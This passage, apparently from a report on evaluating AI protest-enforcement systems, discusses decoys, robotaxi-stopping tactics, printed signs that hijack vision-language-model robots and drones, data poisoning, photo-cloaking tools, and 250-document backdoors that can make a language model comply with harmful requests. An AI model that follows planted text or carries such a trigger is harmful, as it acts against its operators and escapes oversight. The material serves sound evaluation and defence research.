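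The evaluator should ask for availability by district and by hour, because the worst outages would be lost in an average. It should also ask for separate repair times for lightly damaged and destroyed cameras, because a single average would have made France's two-year replacement programme look much shorter. The city can run the test without breaking anything. A team playing the resisters chooses which cameras to switch off and when, up to the number that the resisters' budget and appetite for risk would allow. The evaluator then checks whether the remaining cameras can still support fines for 30% of the people in the square.

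## Testing against decoys, floods of false alarms and misleading signs

Resisters can also overload the system without disabling any cameras. Good face recognition raises very few false alarms when nobody is trying to cause them. But if 100 people in a crowd could each set one off while officers had 90 real targets to stop, about half of the officers' effort would go to the wrong people. Machines that move through the street can be stopped by one person standing in the way, because their makers program them to avoid hurting anyone.

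### How false alarms use up the response

Suppose a city scans 100,000 people, 100 of them wanted, and the software finds 90% of those. That gives 90 correct alerts. If the software also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other 99,900 people, it adds about 100 false alerts. The share of alerts that are right, which engineers call precision, is then

$$\frac{90}{90 + 99.9} \approx 47\%$$

A false-alarm rate of 1% produces 999 false alerts and lowers precision to about 8%, because the rate applies to a group about a thousand times larger than the group of wanted people.

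A person or machine then has to respond to the alerts. In the table's scenario, the city can stop 100 people before the crowd disperses, and it responds to alerts in random order.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Wanted people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% | 90 | 0.3 | 99.7% | 90 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 47 |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 8 |

The software finds the same 90 wanted people in every row, so a test that measured only the detection rate would show no difference between them. The city could improve on these numbers by responding to the strongest matches first. That should work well against accidental false alarms, which usually score just above the threshold, but less well against decoys designed to score high. High turnout alone can also overload the response. A later section examines this possibility using the banned Pride march in Budapest.

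Capacity matters less for fines, since a computer can issue 1,089 as easily as 190. But false alarms then result in mistaken fines, and the office that handles appeals becomes the bottleneck.

London's police have achieved the rate in the top row. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, and Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 in a year from a similar number. At that rate, a crowd of 100,000 would produce a false alarm about one time in three. Precision can still be very poor if no wanted people turn up. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

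But there are no reports of anyone in those crowds trying to set off alerts. A hundred people out of 100,000 would have to do so deliberately to move the city from the top row of the table to the middle one, and about 1,000 to move it to the bottom row.

### Decoys for a face camera

In November 2018, an advert on the side of a passing bus accidentally fooled an automated system in the Chinese city of Ningbo. The camera picked up the face of the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu from the advert, and the system showed her on a public screen as a jaywalker. The traffic police admitted the mistake and promised to upgrade the system. Software that checks whether a face belongs to a moving head would avoid that error, but it might not catch a person wearing a realistic mask.

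The city that fines people in its main square can tolerate very few such errors. If it fines 30% of a crowd of 5,000, it sends 1,500 fines, and its specification allows at most 15 of them to go to the wrong person. Sixteen successful decoys per gathering would therefore exceed the limit. Each would have to imitate a different person who stayed at home, because an operator would soon notice a dozen fines for the same person on the same evening.

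Passing for a particular stranger is also harder than hiding. Even at the 27% success rate that Claudel and colleagues achieved with digital patches, about 60 people in the crowd would have to try it to produce 16 wrong matches. That is still only about 1% of those present, but some resisters would refuse because the wrong matches would put innocent people at risk of punishment.

People who dress identically become decoys for one another. Many protesters in Hong Kong wore black in 2019, partly so that the police could not single anyone out. When a camera can't see a face, a tracker may rely on clothing. Suppose the system is looking for an organiser in a black jacket and a white helmet, and 500 people are dressed that way. A team that can stop only 20 of them, picked at random, has a 4% chance of reaching her. The clothes are cheap, and protesters don't need to know how the software works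 to use them. They don't help anyone whose face is clearly visible, and the tracker may still tell people apart by height or gait.

### What armies have learned from decoys

NATO bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo for 78 days in 1999. The Serbs hid their vehicles and set out decoys for pilots to attack, and estimates of how many tanks NATO hit differ widely.

| Who counted | Tanks |
|---|---|
| NATO pilots | 181 hits claimed |
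| US Department of Defense, June 1999 | 122 destroyed |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 hit, 26 of them total losses |
| A critic citing US Air Force documents | Evidence for 77 hits |
| Serbian commander | 13 lost |

Air Force Magazine (1999) printed the June figure, and NDU Press (2019) gives the September and Serbian ones. The pilots' claims and the figure of 77 come from a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the later name of Air Force Magazine. According to the letter, the assessment reached 93 only by counting 16 strikes as separate kills after first logging them as repeat hits.

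The argument became public in May 2000, when Newsweek obtained an internal Air Force report. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) says the report listed 58 accurate strikes on all kinds of targets, compared with 744 that NATO had called confirmed. Investigators had spent weeks searching Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* replied that Newsweek had only a working draft of one part of the study. The full assessment also used gun-camera video and overhead images, and the magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo* says it required at least two sources for each hit.

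Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. The Serbian commander's figure of 13 lost tanks is best compared with the 26 total losses, because an army can repair a damaged tank or tow it away. Those figures still differ by a factor of two, but that is much less than the gap between 13 and 93.

None of these totals measures how many bombs fell on decoys. If the September assessment is right, 88 of the 181 claimed hits were not separate, confirmed hits on tanks. Even if all 88 were hits on decoys, they would make up slightly less than half of the claims. The popular story that pilots mostly hit decoys therefore contradicts the assessment, and Air & Space Forces Magazine also disputes that story.

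NATO could not tell from its own records how well it was doing. An AI enforcer would have the same problem, because it would log a success each time it stopped or fined a decoy.

In August 2022, Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukraine had a reason to publicise a high number, and outsiders can't easily check it. But an American diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more of these launchers than the United States had sent, which suggests Russia was miscounting or exaggerating. Russia has since mixed cheap unarmed drones with its attack drones, so Ukraine's air defence crews have to use ammunition on both or guess which to ignore.

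A wooden dummy costs a tiny fraction of what a cruise missile costs. City decoys would be cheap too, but they would have to look convincing from nearby. Military decoys work partly because the enemy sees them from far away and can't walk up to them, whereas a street camera is much nearer and a robot could go and check. But a city decoy only has to waste a few minutes.

### Driverless taxis and traffic cones

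In 2023, the group Safe Street Rebel began disabling driverless taxis in San Francisco to protest companies' use of the city as a testing ground. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two people running up to an empty car, putting a traffic cone on its bonnet and cycling away. The car flashed its lights and stayed where it was. KION reported that the group had stopped dozens of cars within two weeks, and that each was stuck until a technician came. The two operators, Waymo and Cruise, had at most about 400 cars on the streets at once.

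Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that developers make such cars as cautious as possible because a safety violation would be very serious. He had studied open-source driving software, not these companies' own, and neither company explained why a cone worked.

Cruise's owner has since abandoned the business, but Waymo has grown greatly and gave 15 million rides in 2025. Its cars still stop for people. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a man attacked a Waymo with three passengers inside for about six minutes that January. The company's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car away while someone stood near it. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that one man has blocked Waymos with his own car and traffic cones around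 30 times since September 2026, then thrown eggs at them. Prosecutors doubted that he had committed a crime, because he hadn't damaged anything. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) puts Waymo's costs at roughly $2,000 in total, or less than $70 per stop.

Getting a stopped car moving again can now be quick. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who came across an unresponsive Waymo at the scene of a shooting. He needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute more to take over the driving and move it. But this takes up an officer and wouldn't help much if 50 cars stopped at once.

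Waymo has already run into that kind of limit without anyone attacking it. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, sometimes asking staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion. In response, it gave the cars more information about outages so that they could act more decisively. On 4 July 2026, crowds and heavy traffic stopped its cars in the road again, according to a letter from San Francisco's mayor quoted in Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026).

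The cars can also fail by driving on when they shouldn't. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from freeways in November after its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo also issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. The report doesn't attribute these failures to reduced caution, but they show why Waymo can't simply program its cars to ignore cones.

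If a machine must stop whenever it might hurt someone, anyone nearby can stop it. A drone that lands when it loses contact with its pilot has a similar weakness. How much this hampers an enforcer depends on its job. A robot blocking a doorway still blocks it after stopping, but a robot that has to follow someone fails as soon as it stops.

An authority that doesn't mind injuring people could remove the rule. The Waymo cases are therefore better evidence about enforcers in a country with courts and a free press than about those of a ruler who is prepared to run people over. Even that ruler would have reasons to keep its robots somewhat cautious, because a robot that drives through crowds will also hit supporters and police officers, and may get stuck or break.

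### Signs that a robot reads

Some newer robots and drones use a vision-language model, an AI model that processes images and text together. It uses the camera image and the operator's request to write out what the machine should do next. But it also reads any writing in the image, and may follow that as if the operator had written it. Unlike data poisoning, which the next section covers, a misleading sign leaves the model itself unchanged.

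In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to find signs that would work across many views of a scene. The search varied the words first, then the colours, size and position. The researchers could send pictures to the model and knew its standing instructions, but had no access to its internal workings. They tested the signs on pictures the search had not used, and later printed some for a small robot car whose path was blocked. The table shows the share of pictures for which each model gave the answer the researchers wanted, with the rate without a sign in brackets.

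| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 71% (0%) | 52% (22%) |
| Finding a particular car from the air | 91% (0%) | 67% (15%) |
| Deciding how to drive | 82% (2%) | 51% (33%) |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 88% (4%) | 54% (17%) |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 93% (4%) | 42% (17%) |

InternVL2.5 often made the wrong driving decision even without a sign, so adding one raised the rate of wrong decisions by only about 18 percentage points. In a flight simulator, where the drone acted on its decisions, it always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign. A sign diverted it to the more dangerous roof in 92% of runs.

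The car-finding task resembles police work because the system was looking for a patrol car. A written sign could turn an ordinary car into a decoy by making the system choose it instead. In the robot car tests, GPT-4o sometimes noted that moving forward could cause a crash but still told the car to proceed because of the sign.

Protesters who wrote whatever came to mind would probably do worse. In the landing task, signs with the researchers' chosen words in plain black and white fooled GPT-4o about 26% of the time, and optimising the signs' appearance as well raised this to 73%. Signs with poorly chosen words fooled it only 6% of the time, even when their appearance was optimised. However, once somebody has found a sign that works, anyone can print copies of it.

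Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested notes that nobody had optimised. They photographed a table of plastic fruit and vegetables, placed one of 20 misleading notes on it, and asked three models how a robot arm should sort the items. The notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The study ran 5,670 trials, but it repeated each combination of note, scene and command ten times with settings that made the answers nearly the same, so that number overstates the evidence. Each model faced 180 different combinations with a misleading note, and no robot arm carried out the answers.

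Simple defences prevented most of the attacks that had succeeded. Telling the model to ignore writing in the scene prevented 75% to 100% of them, depending on the model. Checking the plan in a second step prevented 85% to 100%. Masking all text before the picture reached the model prevented all of them, but it would also stop a robot from reading a press card or a road-closure sign. The models' reasoning also mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, so a program that reviewed this reasoning might catch many of them before the robot acted.

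The weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the weakness to the way these models learn to connect pictures with words. The models in the two experiments above are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones may be better at ignoring stray instructions, but they may also be better at reading them. Burbano and colleagues suspect that their signs carried over to new scenes more reliably with GPT-4o because it reads text well.

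Misleading signs don't affect a camera that only compares faces, because it doesn't follow written instructions. The problem would arise if the city bought drones that take spoken or written orders and flew them over a protest, where hundreds of people may be holding placards.

### What to measure

The evaluator should first measure precision without decoys, then add decoys in steps until the system misses one of its requirements. The number of decoys at that point is more informative than a single precision figure because the evaluator can compare it with the size of the crowd. A referee who knows which volunteers are decoys should keep a separate record of successful stops. If the system logs 200 and the referee counts 110, the system has overcounted its successes, as NATO did in Kosovo.

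Response time should be tested under load. Suppose the city's teams can deal with 30 alerts an hour and 20 real ones arrive, so they keep up easily. If resisters add 20 decoys an hour, the backlog grows by 10 an hour, and after three hours each new alert waits an hour for a response. By then a wanted person has probably gone home. The same test should cover any staff who answer questions from the machines, as Waymo's did during the power cut. If the machines run on vision-language models, the test should also time the model. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for longer, which can delay the machine without changing what it decides.

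Testers should compare the cost of a decoy with the cost of responding to it. If a mask costs €20 and causes ten false alerts before it wears out, each alert costs the protesters €2. A response that occupies two officers for 15 minutes might cost the city €25. The city then spends about 12 times as much per alert as the protesters, but it may have thousands of times as much money, so the ratio alone doesn't decide the outcome. A shortage of officers during the evening is more likely than a shortage of money over the year.

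For machines that move, the evaluator should record how many people it takes to stop one, how long it stays stopped, and how many can be stopped at once before the recovery staff fall behind. If the vendor offers a less cautious setting, the evaluator should repeat the trial with crash-test dummies instead of volunteers. Drones that read text should fly over volunteers with three sets of placards: one with harmless slogans, one the volunteers wrote to confuse the drone, and one designed by a specialist.

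## Testing the data the enforcer learns from and searches

An AI enforcer can have a clear picture of a protester and still fail because the data it learned from or searches are wrong. Some people have tried to cause this by altering photographs of themselves before posting them. The two best-known tools worked against several face recognition networks of their day but failed against others, and they do not affect identity-card photographs the state already holds. Language models are easier to corrupt. In a 2025 experiment, adding 250 corrupted documents to the training data created a hidden flaw in every model tested, even those trained on 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model.

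### Who can make the data wrong

Resisters can poison a training set, the collection of examples a network learns from. *FoggySight* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a few photographs in a face dataset. The network learned to treat a particular pair of glasses as one person's face, so anyone who wore them could pass for that person.

Resisters can also corrupt the reference photographs that a system searches. The network still works properly, but it compares a passer-by with a misleading picture. People can mislead a system without touching any record by hiding their views, because software that learns from their posts learns only what they dare to write.

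| Method | Who can do it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a training set | Anyone whose pictures or text the developer collects; contractors; the vendor's staff | Everyone who later uses the planted pattern |
| Spoiling reference photographs | People who post pictures, if the system searches posted ones; clerks and hackers, if it searches official ones | Only the people whose photographs change |
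| Hiding one's views | Everyone, without any coordination | Systems that predict opinions or censor posts |

An insider can do much more damage than a member of the public. The city in the worked example stores records of a million residents and tolerates wrong names on at most 1% of its fines. A clerk who attached the wrong photographs to records at random would have to alter about 10,000 to reach that limit, but one who knew which 5,000 people planned to attend would have to alter only about 50 of their records. This assumes that each bad record produces a fine for the wrong person as often as a good one produces a correct fine.

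### How Fawkes and LowKey alter a photograph

Researchers released *Fawkes* (2020) to protect people from companies that collect photographs from the web without permission. The user runs each picture through the program before posting it. As *Oriole* (2021) explains, Fawkes chooses a target identity very different from the user's and changes the pixels slightly, so that the network's description of the picture changes a lot while the picture looks almost the same to people. If $f$ is the network that turns a face into a list of numbers, $x$ the user's picture and $x_T$ a picture of the target, the program looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

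$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x_T)\|$$

A company that collects the altered pictures stores the user's name with the wrong numbers. When a street camera later photographs her, her real numbers are far from those on file, so the search misses her or returns someone else, even if she wears nothing to disguise her face.

*LowKey* (2021) works on the same principle. Its makers found it highly effective against commercial face recognition services, but conceded that it doesn't always protect users and that a specially built system might get around it. Neither tool's makers know which network a collector will run, so they design the changes against networks they have and hope the changes also work on the collector's, as the designers of the computed make-up did.

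### Why the collector has the advantage

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, object that the collector can always act after the user. Users can't alter a picture that the collector has already copied, but the collector can keep it for years and try every new network on it. Faces change too slowly to make old pictures useless, since software can recognise a 30-year-old from pictures taken at 20. Someone who wears a scarf to avoid recognition can instead act after the operator, by choosing a new scarf once the software is installed.

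The team tested this on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. It treated 70% of each person's pictures as posted online and the rest as later, unaltered photographs to identify. Each run assumed that one celebrity had altered all their posted pictures, and the team averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The team calls this poisoning, but the altered pictures mostly served as reference photographs for networks trained on other collections.

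Both tools worked against an ordinary network called WebFace, which misidentified their users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who had not altered their pictures. The team then ran the tools on half of the celebrities' pictures and retrained WebFace to give similar numbers to the altered and original versions. After that, it misidentified the tools' users no more often than anyone else. The retraining required only access to the tools, which anyone could run.

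A second program learned to spot altered pictures. It found 99.8% of them, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged had in fact been altered. Police could use such a detector to discard altered pictures or to find out who had tried to hide.

A collector who had never heard of the tools could also defeat them by switching to another network.

| Tool | Released | Worked against | Failed against |
|---|---|---|---|
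| Fawkes, original version | July 2020 | WebFace, which it was built to fool | Every other network tested |
| Fawkes, updated version | April 2021 | Celeb1M, its new target, and several other standard networks | MagFace and an adapted version of OpenAI's CLIP |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard networks, including MagFace | The adapted CLIP |

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that a collector can "just wait" for better software. Their results on faces support a slightly different conclusion, that the changes don't reliably carry over to unfamiliar networks, whatever their age. The updated Fawkes failed against CLIP and MagFace, which had already come out in January and March 2021. The evidence that waiting helps comes from a separate test on photographs of ordinary objects. The team altered these to fool four leading networks from around 2015, and the changes also fooled other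 networks of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

Users can't easily make up for poorly protected pictures that are already online. When the team altered half of someone's pictures with the original Fawkes and half with the updated one, Celeb1M's error rate was only 6%, compared with 100% for the update alone. A single unaltered picture also greatly weakened the protection, and most people have at least one online, often because a friend posted it. The Fawkes and FoggySight papers suggest that users could help one another by posting misleading pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that the collector could use only pictures from before the tools existed.

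The experiments protected one person at a time and used clean, already cropped pictures, which probably made the collector's task easier. They don't show what would happen if 100,000 people altered their pictures together. That might give the collector more bad data, but it would also give it more examples for learning to recognize the alterations.

The objection hardly matters for a state, which doesn't need anyone's posted pictures. It holds photographs from identity cards, passports and driving licences, each with a verified name. Some countries let applicants supply their own picture, which gives them a small chance to alter it first, but printing and scanning may remove such fine changes. An authority can prevent this by taking the pictures itself. Posted pictures matter more where the law bars the police from using official records, or where the protesters are foreigners who don't appear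 in them.

### Removing the protection from images

Artists use similar programs, such as Glaze and NightShade, to alter their work so that image generators can't learn from it. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that removes these alterations. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed detects altered images, learns from public examples what the alterations look like, and then takes them out. It found 99.98% of the images that NightShade had altered and didn't flag any clean ones. The researchers could make as many examples of altered images as they liked because the protection programs are freely available.

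A collector may not need a special tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models that turn one image into another can defeat several kinds of protection, and predicts that the threat will grow as those models improve. LightShed's results concern artists' images, so the exact rates may not apply to faces. But artists, like Fawkes users, can't strengthen the protection on a picture that somebody has already downloaded.

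### A flaw planted by 250 documents

The collector can only remove poisoned data it notices. A backdoor is a flaw that stays hidden until a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the input, so a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary accuracy test.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text it takes to plant a backdoor. The team, mainly from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Larger models were trained on more text, as is usual. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

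With 250 documents, models of every size wrote normally until they saw the trigger and then produced gibberish. The team measured how unpredictable the text became. An increase of 50 meant noticeable damage, and successful attacks caused increases above 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text.

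Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text. A larger training set would then protect a model, because only a big group could write enough text to poison it. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, one determined person can write enough of them.

The team found the same pattern when it gave existing models extra training. In one test, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. An enforcer's vendor would probably adapt an existing model this way, using examples from contractors, so one disloyal contractor might be enough to plant a trigger.

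Gibberish is a fairly mild failure for an AI enforcer, because a censorship program that suddenly produced nonsense would alert its operator. A trigger that made the program approve a banned post would be more useful to resisters, because nobody would see an error. More training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. It is also less certain that 250 documents would be enough for the largest current models, since 13 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards.

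This could affect drones that run on a vision-language model, or a program that reads posts to find out when the next gathering is. It doesn't directly affect the city's face cameras, because their software doesn't learn from web text.

### How large a group has to be

Souly and colleagues studied a single attacker who wrote all the poisoned documents, but each member of a crowd controls only their own data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked how large a share of the population must cooperate to change what a system learns. They had gig workers and online platforms in mind, but the mathematics also applies to residents and an authority.

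Suppose the city trains a program on a million residents' travel records to predict who will attend a banned gathering. The resisters want it to learn that anyone who shows a certain odd travel habit is harmless. They adopt the habit and stay away from gatherings while the city collects its data. Later, people who want to attend adopt the habit too. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the theorem in its simplest form:

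$$S(\alpha) \geq 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot \xi$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the population that joins the group. The signal is the pattern its members add to their data, and $\xi$ is the share of ordinary data that already contains it. $S(\alpha)$ is the probability that the trained system gives the result the group wants for a randomly chosen person who shows the signal.

The system gives each pattern the label that most often goes with it, so the group can lose on a particular version of the signal only if the ordinary data with that version outweigh the group's data with it. The ordinary data that carry the signal have a total weight of $(1-\alpha)\xi$, and the group's data have a weight of $\alpha$. The group can therefore lose on at most a share $(1-\alpha)\xi/\alpha$ of its data.

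| Residents who join | Guaranteed success if 1 in 10,000 others have the habit | If 1 in 100 others have it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 90% | No guarantee |
| 100 (0.01%) | Almost none | No guarantee |

These are minimum values, so a group without a guarantee may still succeed. The table shows that a rare signal can make up for a group's small size. If nobody else shows the signal, $\xi$ is zero and the formula guarantees complete success to a group of any size. But no real system learns from a single example, and 100 documents were too few in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, so a minimum number still applies. Their trigger was presumably very rare in ordinary text, which may be why the share of poisoned text mattered so little.

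Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, which a language model tagged with up to ten computing skills. The group added a rare formatting symbol to its résumés. When members could also change the skill labels, they controlled the result with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés (less than 0.5%). When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label (1% to 5% of the whole set), and they still couldn't reliably make that label the model's top choice.

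The difference matters because authorities usually assign the labels themselves. In the travel example, members get around this by staying at home to earn the label "harmless", which means they must first skip several protests. More training made the attack easier because a better-trained model learns rare patterns more thoroughly, so a vendor can't count on a more accurate system to resist it.

The theorem also assumes that the authority trains on everything and never looks for the signal. A habit that 10,000 people know about won't stay secret for long. The signal is effective because it is rare, but that also makes it easy to find. An authority that finds it can delete the records containing it or treat the habit as evidence of guilt. Even if the authority doesn't notice, the signal will start to correlate with attendance as soon as protesters use it, and the next round of training could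 then reverse its meaning.

Getting people to join is another obstacle. Hardt and colleagues suppose that taking part costs each member $c$, and that people who don't take part still get a share $\gamma$ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile for a self-interested person only if

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the cost of joining is 0.2 of the full benefit and outsiders get half of that benefit, people join once the chance of success exceeds 40%. If outsiders get 90%, the chance would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible. In the travel example, anyone who learns the habit can benefit from it, so the organisers would have to rely on people who care about more than their own fines.

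Later work has made the theory more realistic:

- *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) lets a group estimate its chances from its members' pooled data, and includes a term for how far everyone else's data counteract the signal.
- *Sync or Sink* (2025) examines members who carry out the plan imperfectly. Mistakes in the labels did the most harm, so organisers may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than with a larger, careless one.
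- *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers a firm that trains with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that no single person's data can change the model much.
- *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) provides the first theory of several groups acting on one system, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) offers a statistical framework for the same situation.

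Groups in a real protest movement could easily work against one another. If one group used the travel habit to mark people as harmless while another adopted it on the way to gatherings, their efforts would cancel out.

### What people do not say

People can also degrade the data without organising. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints the abstract of a paper in which the political scientist Eddie Yang describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". People who fear punishment keep their views to themselves, so the data contain fewer examples of dissent, and AI that learns from the data gets worse at recognising dissent.

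Suppose 1,000 people in a city are ready to protest, but only 50 say so online. The other 950 write about football and the weather, and a program that learns from everyone's posts is trained on those. In a crisis those 950 start to speak openly, and the program's training data contains few examples of what they now write.

Yang tested the argument on censorship in China. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, explains that Yang scored 10 million posts from the social network Weibo with a political-sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company, to approximate the software that real censors use. The AI became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased, and the drop was larger during crises. Training on more censored posts made almost no difference, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter,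 which China's censors don't control, improved accuracy significantly.

The Twitter result gives rulers a way to reduce the problem. Its usefulness is limited because people inside China often discuss politics in a very different style from people on Western platforms (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Today's language models are trained on a great deal of uncensored text and might do better than the software Yang studied. But Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. A government-backed encyclopedia there has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. A model that learns mainly from Chinese text therefore still depends heavily on government-controlled sources.

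It is doubtful that self-censorship should count as resistance. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) ran a survey experiment in Kazakhstan and found that people who believed they were under surveillance were less willing to express political views. This supports the first step of Yang's argument, but Karpa concludes that self-censorship also makes authoritarian rule more stable. A ruler may accept worse predictions in return for silence, at least until a crisis.

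Better software might not remove the dilemma. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that a regime can only choose which kind of error it prefers, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt, and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures. Face recognition has the same threshold problem, but the data here are less reliable. A face on file at least belongs to the right person, while a loyal post may come from someone waiting for a chance to protest.

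A protester can't avoid being recognized by the city's cameras by staying silent, because her face is on file whatever she has written. Her silence matters if the city uses predictions to decide when to bring in extra cameras or whom to put on a watchlist.

### What to check

The evaluator should ask where every set of data comes from and who can change it. To test the reference photographs, a referee could attach the wrong pictures to 50 volunteers' records and measure how long the city takes to notice. The city could catch many such changes by comparing the stored picture with a new one taken whenever a resident visits a public office. It should also log every change to a record and the name of the employee who made it.

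If the enforcer includes a language model, the referee should plant a backdoor in a copy of the data that the vendor uses to adapt the model. The vendor has to find the poisoned examples without knowing the trigger. The referee should repeat this with 50, 250 and 1,000 examples, because poisoning a fixed percentage of the data would miss the small numbers of examples that worked for Souly and colleagues. Testing a model that somebody else trained is harder, since the evaluator can't inspect the original data and would have to guess the trigger.

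An evaluator testing a program that predicts unrest should train a copy only on data from before a past crisis, then test it on the weeks of that crisis. Accuracy in an ordinary month is weak evidence of accuracy during a crisis, when the authority would need the program most.

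## Letting the opponent adapt over repeated rounds

The tests so far mostly set a finished system against methods chosen beforehand. A resisting population learns how the system works and changes its methods to suit, and systems do much worse against such adaptive opponents. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences for language models. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. To find out how the city's cameras will perform at the sixth gathering, an evaluator therefore has to let the volunteers study their failed attempts and try again.

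### Why one round misleads

If a vendor learns that snoods defeat its software, it can retrain the software on snoods and pass the same test a month later. The second test mostly measures how well the software handles snoods.

Research on manipulated images has been through many such cycles. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and got around all of them. By 2020, developers were testing nearly all their defences against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017 or earlier. But they often reused an attack designed to beat a different defence. Tramèr's team read each paper and its source code, guessed where the defence might be weak, tried an attack and revised the guess. Its final attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the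 developers' own, so the developers probably lacked a tester who wanted the defence to fail.

The twelve defences from 2025 were meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers out of a model, or outsiders from hiding instructions in text the model reads. One defence, which involved training a model on known attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of those from a search program that adapted to it. The most resistant of four filters still failed 71% of the time.

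Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 people. The search program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while in each case at least one participant succeeded. This is a fair model of a crowd that shares what works, but it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program.

These percentages describe language models and don't carry over to face cameras. But the pattern also appears with physical objects, such as the clothing that beat nine defences after its designers accounted for the strongest one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that new defences have continued to be proposed and broken. It finds that adversarial training has held up best, but works poorly for very large models, doesn't protect against other kinds of attack and somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

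### Nine rounds of attack and repair in Go

The clearest record of what happens when both sides keep adapting comes from the board game Go. Two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

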